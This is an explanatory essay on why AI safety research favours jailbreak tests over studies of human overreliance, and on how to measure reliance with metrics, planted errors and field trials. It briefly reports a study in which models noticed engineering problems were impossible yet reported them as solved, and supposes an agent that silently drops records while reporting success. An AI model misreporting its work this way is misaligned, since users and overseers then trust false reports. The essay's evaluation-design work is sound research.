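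People who take part in safety tests usually judge the model's answers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of Google, which asked experts to judge its Gemini models' answers to 50 adversarial questions about weapons of mass destruction. An expert's rating doesn't show whether a tired nurse would notice a mistake, or what a terrorist could do with accurate information. Research on both overreliance and jailbreaks therefore suffers from a lack of participants who use the models rather than judge them. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) had already proposed testing how people interact with a model, as well as what the model can do and how it affects society.

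### Why safety researchers seldom study users

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. In every discipline analysed, researchers did less human research than they thought would be useful. One interviewee said, "we try very hard to avoid humans". Researchers named lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money. Technical researchers preferred human methods less strongly than social researchers did and collaborated less often with other disciplines.

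Studying how people use AI can cost far more than computational work. One researcher had to give up a neuroscience study of AI users that would have cost about $300,000, while another estimated that computational work costs less than $1,000 a paper.

Counting papers therefore exaggerates the gap in spending. With 467 attack papers and 24 human studies, spending would be equal if the average human study cost about 19 times as much as the average attack paper. The first interviewee's figure is 300 times the second's, but the first was for an unusually expensive kind of study, and the second probably leaves out salaries.

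Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest other reasons, though they acknowledge that these rest heavily on their own perceptions. A tester can spot a harmful reply by reading it, but dependence may show only over many conversations, so academics who need to publish quickly will prefer to study harmful replies. Academics also tend to follow the AI companies, which have more money and computing power.

If researchers learn more from the first studies of a problem than from later ones, the imbalance is a reason to move some effort from attacks to studies of users. They will probably learn more from the 25th study of users than from the 468th attack on a model. Both kinds of research need repeating as models change.

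### What developers test

Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the system cards and technical reports of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, from 2022 to 2025. System cards are documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Developers discussed malicious use from early on, and gave more space to cyberattacks and weapons in the last two years of the period. They gave very little space to deskilling and addiction.

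Developers have begun to test for some causes of overreliance. In 2025, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude 4 reported results on sycophancy as well as jailbreaks. Later that year, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. But these tests measure how a model replies, so a model could pass all of them and still give wrong answers that most of its users accept.

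Developers' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers that would lead a developer to add safeguards or hold back a model, are narrower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies typically monitor two to four of these risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four. Manipulation is the closest of these to overreliance, but a person can overrely on a model that does not manipulate them.

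OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk. The risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Overreliance would have trouble meeting at least two of these, since it is decades old and much of its harm builds up slowly. The criteria make sense for deciding whether to stop a release, because a company can correct a slow harm later, provided someone is measuring it.

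Silva mentions an exception, the AI company Cohere, whose framework covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use.

Even people who study neglected harms can leave out overreliance. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) scores developers on how well they report seven kinds of social impact. These include bias, privacy, environmental effects and the labour of content moderators, but not overreliance.

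### Laws about disasters and laws about oversight

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In the earlier worked example, overreliance causes $1.25 billion in losses a year through 25 million separate mistakes. Those losses would fall outside the definition however large the total grew, because they don't come from a single incident.

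The European Union's AI Act covers both problems separately. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which it names explicitly. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Most everyday chatbot use isn't high-risk under the Act. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act's code of practice names the same four risks that developers' frameworks cover.

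Awareness may be only a partial remedy, since explaining automation errors to Skitka's students reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
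|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |

The first row is the closest match to jailbreaks, since it includes manipulating a system into unsafe behaviour. It has four times as many mentions as overreliance and three times as many detailed treatments. The study's appendix swaps the definitions of the second and third rows, so their counts may be swapped too. The collection leaves out general laws, such as those on medical negligence and defective products, which may cover many of the mistakes people make with AI.

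State governments seem to have different concerns. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports by 18 state committees on AI and found that 27 percent mentioned risks such as overreliance, while 13 percent mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. The difference is only two or three reports, but it is some evidence that not all policymakers are preoccupied with catastrophe.

Some safety and consumer bodies already treat reliance on chatbots as a hazard. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, put the misuse of AI chatbots first in its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026*. It used "misuse" in something close to the 1997 sense, to mean relying on chatbots for medical purposes nobody has validated them for. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers.

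### An "emerging" risk with a long history

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists overreliance among the "emerging" risks of AI, but the problem is familiar to aviation psychologists, and Parasuraman and Riley described it in 1997. By 2012 Goddard had found 74 relevant studies of automation bias, three times as many as the human studies Silva found in six years of AI safety papers.

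Overreliance is therefore not a neglected subject in general. An AI company that wanted to know why people stop checking AI answers could learn a lot from old experiments in flight simulators. It would still need some new experiments, because the pilots in the old ones either followed a directive or didn't, while a chatbot's user may accept half of an answer, argue with the rest and ask again. The researchers best placed to help often work in different departments from technical safety researchers and publish in different journals, and Bo's survey suggests that the two groups don't work together much.

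### Who thinks what should come first?

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring and reducing overreliance must become central to language model research and deployment. Some of them work at OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, so the idea has support among people who work on safety. They concede that there is little evidence of harm so far, but attribute this partly to the lack of good ways to measure it. They argue against waiting for proof because harms such as deskilling may be hard to undo.

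People who worry about catastrophes make much the same argument about jailbreaks, and it has the same weakness, because we can't decide how much to spend from a lack of evidence alone. That lack is a better reason to measure overreliance, and so find out whether the problem is large, than to redesign every assistant to prevent it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes a similar dilemma for governments, which may get the evidence they need only when it is too late to act. It covers both novices who use AI maliciously and users who mistake fluent answers for reliable ones.

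Others put severe harm first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Noetel (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. The experts judged that the most severe harms of the next five years would probably come from sources such as dangerous AI capabilities. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, who argued that no other issue will matter once everyone is extinct.

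Tegmark is right about extinction, but neither his point nor the experts' severity ratings settle how to divide a research budget. That depends on how much each risk would fall with more work. Severity does matter, though, and someone who thinks better safeguards would noticeably lower the risk of a pandemic has good reason to put them first.

### Who notices the mistake, and who pays?

A third view is that ordinary mistakes will correct themselves. Users will abandon assistants that mislead them, courts will punish careless professionals, and better models will make fewer errors. The apparent fall in new court cases involving AI-invented citations is some evidence for this view, since Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools.

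This works best when someone notices the mistake quickly and the person who should have checked pays for it. Many mistakes aren't like that.

| Mistake | Who is likely to notice | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Code that won't run | The programmer, within a minute | The programmer |
| An invented case in a court brief | The opposing lawyer or the judge | The lawyer, and sometimes the client |
| A strong argument missing from a brief | Probably nobody | The client |
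| A dangerous lump that a chatbot called harmless | The patient, months later | The patient |
| A security hole in a shop's website | An attacker | The shop and its customers |

The earlier rule for checking an answer can show how much this matters. Checking is worthwhile overall when the expected loss it prevents, p × d × L, is greater than its cost, c. But a person who looks only at their own costs will check when

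t × b × p × d × L > c,

where t is the chance that someone notices the error and traces it back to them, and b is the share of the loss that they then have to pay.

For the invented case, the earlier figures gave an expected saving of $99 from a $10 check. If t is 90 percent and b is 80 percent, the lawyer saves about $71, so looking the case up is worth it to him. Now suppose there is a 2 percent chance that an AI-written brief leaves out an argument worth $100,000 to the client, and a $300 review would catch half of such omissions. The review saves $1,000 on average, but if t is 5 percent and b is 50 percent, the lawyer's share is $25, so he'll skip it. The court would have to make him pay twelve times as much for the review to be worth $300 to him.

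Professional liability also doesn't protect people who use a chatbot at home, because no professional is involved. A patient whose cancer went untreated could try to sue the developer, but she would have to show that the chatbot's answer caused the delay and that the delay made her condition worse.

Competition has similar limits. It gives developers good reason to fix errors that users notice, which helps explain why they work so hard on hallucination, but less reason to fix errors that users never discover. Users also often prefer an assistant that agrees with them. Chalkidis and Søgaard add that companies have no obvious financial incentive to encourage people to use their products less, even when that would help users keep their skills. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice, which would lower t.

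Markets do even less to curb deliberate misuse. A grandmother who loses her savings to a voice-cloning scam can't switch to a safer assistant, because she wasn't using one. This is a good argument for requiring developers to maintain safeguards even if their customers don't ask for them. It also applies to overreliance when someone other than the user bears the loss, such as a client, a patient or a shop's customers. When the loss is minor and falls on the user, as with a spoiled cake, the user's annoyance probably puts enough pressure on developers.

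## How could evaluations measure overreliance?

To measure overreliance, researchers have to give people some wrong answers from an assistant and record how they respond. That usually takes hundreds of participants, whereas a developer can run a jailbreak test overnight with none. Researchers can also test the model alone or use simulated users, but so far these methods don't predict people's behavior well.

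### Why a jailbreak test is cheaper

A basic jailbreak test needs only a list of prompts and a grader. Each prompt asks for something the model should refuse, and the grader, often another model, marks whether it refused. If a reply costs three cents to produce and grade, running a thousand prompts costs $30, and the developer can reuse the prompts on every new version.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* points out that most safety tests score single replies, which suits risks that a grader can judge from the reply alone. For example, a grader can recognize a phishing email without knowing who asked for it. A wrong answer about tax is different because it does harm only if somebody acts on it.

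Finding out what people do with an assistant's answers usually means paying participants. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, paid 77 people $25 each, $1,925 in all, for about an hour and a half to study one assistant on three tasks. Jailbreak tests are cheap partly because they stop at the model's reply. Testing whether a criminal could use that reply would also require participants.

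### Counting what people do

Asking people how much they rely on an AI is a weak substitute for observing their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between what people said about their reliance and how often they followed the AI's advice. Squaring that correlation shows that the questionnaire accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

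Researchers can measure overreliance from a person's behaviour in several ways, and the results can be very different. Suppose a loan officer predicts whether each of 400 past borrowers repaid. She gives a first answer, sees an AI's prediction, and gives a final answer. The researchers know who repaid.

| Her first answer | AI's prediction | Borrowers | Times her final answer matches the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
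| Right | Wrong | 60 | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 100 | 70 |
| Right | Right | 200 | 200 |

The two simplest measures ignore her first answer:

Acceptance rate when the AI is wrong = wrong predictions accepted / all wrong predictions = 64 / 100 = 64%

Rejection rate when the AI is right = right predictions rejected / all right predictions = 30 / 300 = 10%

The 64 percent includes 40 borrowers about whom she was already wrong, so the AI didn't mislead her there. The switch fraction leaves those out. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as

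Switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements = (24 + 70) / 160 = 59%.

But the switch fraction mixes good switches with bad ones. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore split it into two parts:

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice = 36 / 60 = 60%

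Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice = 70 / 100 = 70%

In 60 cases, the loan officer's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. She switched to the AI's answer in 24 of them, so her overreliance rate by this measure is 40 percent.

A second loan officer shows why both parts are necessary. He gives the same first answers as the first officer, but switches to 50 of the 60 wrong predictions and 44 of the 100 right ones. His switch fraction is also 59 percent. Both officers start at 65 percent accuracy, but the AI raises hers to 76.5 percent and lowers his to 63.5 percent.

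Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person with the AI does better than either would alone. The first officer narrowly meets this standard, since the AI alone was right 75 percent of the time. The standard seems too strict for very accurate systems, because a sensible user of an AI that is right 99 percent of the time may be unable to improve on its answers.

Some researchers prefer a single score. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. The first officer's score would be 70 / 40 = 1.75. Someone who followed only 35 percent of the right advice and 20 percent of the wrong advice would get the same score, despite ignoring much more of the right advice.

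A single score also may not show where an improvement came from. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, so the explanations didn't measurably help people catch errors.

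It also matters whether a person follows the AI too often or follows it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the losses from each. The first officer made 54 mistakes when she and the AI disagreed. If she had followed it just as often but only when it was right, she would have made six. She would have made 60 by always following it and 100 by never following it. Telling her to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would therefore do little good. She needs help telling its good predictions from its bad ones.

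### When the answer is a number

For estimates such as prices, researchers use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the AI's that the person moves:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

If someone values a used car at $8,000, the AI's estimate is $12,000 and the person settles on $11,000, the weight is 3,000 / 4,000, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that if people combine estimates according to how precise they think each one is, a weight w between 0 and 1 implies that they consider the AI's estimate w / (1 − w) times as precise as their own. In the car example, that is three times as precise.

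The measure can't show whether relying on the AI that much was wise. The person gave the AI's estimate three times the weight of their own, which doubled their error if the car was really worth $9,000. The ratio is also unstable when the person's first estimate is close to the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, notes that the ratio is undefined when the two estimates are equal and negative when people move away from the advice.

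All the measures that use a first answer require people to decide before seeing the AI's advice, as 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis did. Few people do this with a chatbot, and making them do it is a known way to reduce overreliance. A study that needs to imitate ordinary use could instead compare people who see the advice immediately with a separate group who never see it. This wouldn't show each person's first answer, but it would still show how many errors the advice caused on average.

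### Tests without people

The easiest tests to run involve only the model. A sycophancy test checks whether a model abandons a right answer under pressure, and a confidence test checks whether it sounds more certain than it should. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes one such experiment, in which a model answered a question and then received advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy. The researchers made up the advice, so they could control whether it agreed with the first model and see when that model changed its answer.

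*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested current models, including GPT-6 Astra, on impossible engineering problems and matching solvable ones. A model could notice that a problem was impossible and still report it as solved. A user who reads only the report has no reason to look further. Tests like this can measure how often a model falsely reports success, but not how many users believe it.

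Simulated users, which are language models told to act like people, might be able to replace human participants in evaluations of overreliance. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) checked them against a human experiment, *Rel-A.I* (2024). In that experiment, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to use the finished answer or look the question up. They chose to use the answer 83 to 90 percent of the time when the wording was confident and 6 to 15 percent of the time when it was doubtful.

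The best simulated user in the main comparison was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Guessing the overall human average every time would have been off by 27.2, so the simulation was only slightly better. One small model chose to look up every answer. Wang and Hu used open models, and stronger ones might do better, but greater ability doesn't reliably make a model more like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who dealt with a customer-service agent. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

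The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all the necessary information at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they adjusted to it where real people would have objected. Correcting the results by a fixed amount wouldn't solve this, because *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users made an agent look better than it was with real users on moderately hard tasks and worse on the hardest ones. Simulated users may be useful for finding faults in a study's instructions before anyone pays participants, but not for estimating how many people accept errors.

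### Planted errors

Planted errors can show whether a remedy works, as in the medical experiments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) planted them in whole conversations. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong one with others.

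When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent, which was not a reliable difference. These participants had no way to learn which kind of assistant they had, partly because the questions were hard. In an earlier check, students got only 47 percent of them right.

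Giving participants feedback on the AI's answers can make overreliance look much rarer than it is in ordinary life, where people often never find out that an answer was wrong. An evaluation should give participants only as much feedback as users of the product get.

Published acceptance rates are hard to compare. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted 61 percent of wrong suggestions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), AI misled question-answering teams in 1.7 percent of the cases where their first answer was right. The teams may have been better judges, but the second figure is also a share of all right first answers, whether or not the AI was wrong. Calculated that way, the first loan officer's overreliance rate would be 9 percent (24 out of 260) instead of 40 percent.

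Other studies measure different outcomes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists outcomes including accuracy, self-reported reliance, follow-up questions and willingness to share false information. Researchers who want others to pool their results should publish the full table of first answers, advice and final answers.

### Five patterns in chat sessions

Interaction logs come from real use, and companies have many of them. But they mostly show the potential for harm, as with the 1.5 million Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, because people act on advice after they close the chat. Logs would be more useful if some behaviour in the chat reliably correlated with users accepting errors.

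Liu and colleagues looked for such behaviour by giving participants an assistant, based on GPT-4, that was instructed to make particular mistakes and defend them. Participants ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted mistakes that remained in the finished work. For the ranking, they measured how much worse people did with the assistant than without it.

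A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. Software then grouped similar 10- to 60-second stretches of activity, and the researchers found five patterns.

| Behaviour | With high overreliance | With low overreliance | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards | Trip |
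| Reading the task | Pattern absent | Careful reading at the start | Summary, trip |
| Consulting the assistant | Back to its answer for each item | One look, then independent work | Ranking |
| Editing | Quick scrolling to an obvious place, then a long copy or paste | Precise changes to particular passages | Summary |
| Hesitating | A long pause, then questions to the assistant, then acceptance | Pattern absent | Ranking |

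Hesitation is the most surprising of these, because asking follow-up questions looks like checking. One participant told the assistant why they disagreed and reported that "it convinced me". Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking follow-up questions and clicks on sources to see how carefully people check, but Liu's result is a reason to count the two separately.

It is too early to use these patterns as a detector. None appeared in all three tasks, the hesitation pattern was based on nine people, and Liu and colleagues say they have too little data for a predictive model. The link with copying is partly automatic, because anyone who pastes a paragraph containing a mistake keeps the mistake unless they edit it. Participants also had only 15 minutes per task, so some may have copied to save time. If an assistant is nearly always right, most people who copy whole paragraphs will be copying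 correct ones, and a detector would interrupt them unnecessarily.

### Field trials and long follow-up

A field trial can measure overreliance when people have something to lose. For example, a tax-software company could show sources beside its assistant's answers for a random half of its customers, then have accountants audit a sample of returns from both halves. The difference in errors would show whether the sources helped. Without the audit, the company would know only whether customers clicked on the sources.

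Field trials measure the overall effect of a change but may not reveal why that effect occurred. For instance, the experiment in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks measured loneliness and well-being, but not how many wrong answers they had stopped accepting.

Measuring slow effects such as deskilling takes months of follow-up. Researchers would have to test how well users work without the assistant at the start and end of the study, and compare them with people who never had it. Such studies are expensive, and the participants who drop out may be those who relied on the assistant most or least. Raees and Papangelis note that most reliance studies measure one-off interactions, so little is known about how reliance changes over time.

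### Error rates and stakes that aren't realistic

Planted errors are usually far more common than real ones, and this difference can reverse a study's conclusion. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was 86 percent accurate. To get enough errors, they chose reviews on which the AI was right only half the time. Among participants who saw no explanations, the AI's advice lowered accuracy from 55.5 to 53.9 percent.

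Their two-part measure lets us estimate what would have happened at the AI's normal accuracy. These participants switched to right advice 29.6 percent of the time when they had been wrong, and to wrong advice 28.1 percent of the time when they had been right. If they were equally good at the reviews the AI got right and wrong, the change in accuracy would have been

0.86 × 0.445 × 0.296 − 0.14 × 0.555 × 0.281 = 0.091,

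a gain of about 9 percentage points. The estimate assumes that people would behave the same way with a better AI, when they would probably check it less. A study can test this by giving participants a long run of correct answers and planting one error near the end. Waiting for natural errors is rarely practical. If an assistant is wrong 3 percent of the time, researchers would need more than 13,000 answers to collect 400 mistakes.

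Stakes in experiments are also artificial, and payment rules can encourage the behaviour researchers want to measure. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised assistants affect people over time, asked participants for unusual uses of a paperclip. An assistant offered 20 suggestions, ten of them impossible. The researchers promised ten cents for each plausible use, up to 20, and another $2 if all 20 were plausible. Participants who couldn't think of ten good uses to add couldn't earn the $2, so they lost nothing by copying the impossible suggestions too. A deduction for each impossible use would have given everyone a reason to check.

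The participants may also be unrepresentative. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies used members of the public, and seven used a simulated AI. Such studies are suitable for learning how the public uses chatbots, but not for predicting how an accountant will use one at work.

### Open-ended tasks and changing models

Many requests to assistants have no single right answer, and people may use only part of a reply. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measures for each of these difficulties.

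| Feature of assistants | Difficulty | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | No single moment of acceptance | How much advice the user has adopted after each turn |
| Long, partly correct answers | Users accept some parts and reject others | How much of each part survives the user's editing |
| Use for every kind of task | Success means different things | Whether the user completed the task, sometimes checked weeks later |
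| Subjective questions | No agreed right answer | Progress toward the user's goal, well-being and later behaviour |
| Fluent, persuasive wording | Good writing looks like accuracy | Reliance compared with actual correctness, using planted errors |

They also propose defining overreliance as using the assistant and not getting the result one wanted. This outcome-based definition works better for groups than for individuals. A job applicant may send an excellent letter written with AI and still lose to a better candidate. But if 500 applicants with an assistant get fewer interviews than 500 similar applicants without one, the assistant has probably hurt their chances.

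Evaluations can also plant a clear mistake in an open-ended task. There are many good ways to write a report, but giving the wrong year for an event is an error in any of them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gave people five writing projects, three of which contained errors, and counted it as overreliance when someone accepted a faulty draft.

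Finally, a developer may update the model during a study. If the new version makes fewer mistakes, a warning introduced at the same time will seem to work. Researchers can avoid this by using a fixed version, or by assigning people to the warning and no-warning groups over the same period. They should also save every reply, because even a fixed model can answer the same question differently. In the test with impossible engineering problems, the researchers repeated two comparisons between model versions about a day later, and only one of the differences appeared again.

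### How to plant an omission

Most of these studies plant false statements. To study omission errors, researchers have to leave out information and see whether anyone notices.

An evaluation could ask people to find the problems in a building contract that has six known ones. Some participants would get an assistant's list of all six, some would get a list with one missing, and some would work without an assistant. If 60 percent of those with the incomplete list miss the unlisted problem, compared with 40 percent of those without an assistant, the incomplete list raised the miss rate by 20 percentage points.

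Researchers should vary which problem is missing, since some are easier to spot than others. They should ask participants if they would sign the contract, because asking whether the list is complete would prompt them to look for gaps. The incomplete list shouldn't also contain a false alarm. The prescribing software in the Australian experiment made both errors, which makes it hard to know which one distracted people. Most lists should be complete, so that participants don't come to expect a gap.

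The same method works for agents. An agent asked to copy 2,000 customer records to a new system could leave out 30 and report success. Anyone who opened both systems could see the record counts. Researchers would measure how many people compared the counts before telling a colleague the job was done.

### One scale for both risks

To compare overreliance with jailbreaks, a test has to trace each from the model's behaviour to a person's action and then to a loss. Fake invoices would be a good test case because both risks can lead to the same loss, a payment to a fraudster.

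Volunteers would play the staff of a company and earn real bonuses for paying genuine invoices and refusing fake ones. To test overreliance, the staff would ask an assistant whether an invoice was genuine. To test jailbreaks, other volunteers would try to get the assistant to write fake invoices, which would go to the staff alongside fakes written without the assistant. The figures below are invented.

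| Step | Overreliance | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 fake invoices checked with the assistant | 1,000 attempts to get a fake invoice written |
| Model's behaviour | Calls 4% genuine | Complies with 20% |
| Staff who pay | 50%, compared with 30% without the assistant | 35%, compared with 30% for fakes written without it |
| Extra payments | 40 × 0.20 = 8 | 200 × 0.05 = 10 |
| Loss at $5,000 each | $40,000 | $50,000 |

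The test should then try a remedy for each problem, because whether a problem is underrated depends on how much harm extra effort would prevent. If a better display cut the share of staff who paid after a wrong approval from 50 to 40 percent, it would save $20,000 per 1,000 fake invoices. If a stronger safeguard halved the number of successful jailbreaks, it would save $25,000 per 1,000 attempts. The harm prevented per dollar is each saving multiplied by how often the situation arises in a year, divided by the cost of the remedy. The saving from the display should be reduced by the cost of any genuine invoices that staff refuse to pay, and the saving from the safeguard by the cost of any legitimate requests it blocks.

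This test can't measure the harm a pandemic would cause. For biological weapons, researchers can measure the model's behaviour and, using harmless stand-in tasks, how much it helps people. Zhang and colleagues measured part of that help by comparing novices with and without AI. Estimating deaths from these measurements still requires forecasts. Attackers can also rely too much on AI, so a display that helped everyone notice an assistant's mistakes might also help someone trying to make a weapon.

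The number of people needed to detect the ten-point fall in acceptance follows from a standard formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the acceptance rates without and with the new display. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive if there is none, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.4, a study needs 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per group (770 in all), if each person sees one planted error. The studies in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged 309 participants. With about 40 people per group, as in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, a study could reliably detect only a fall of about 29 points from 50 percent.

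Planting several errors per person reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because someone who accepts one error is likely to accept the next. If each person saw four errors and the correlation between the same person's responses was 0.3, each group would need about 183 people.

The same formula applies to jailbreak prompts. Detecting a fall in their success rate from 50 to 40 percent also takes about 385 tests of each version, if the prompts are varied enough to count as separate tests. At three cents each, the 770 prompts would cost about $23, compared with $19,250 to pay 770 people $25 each.
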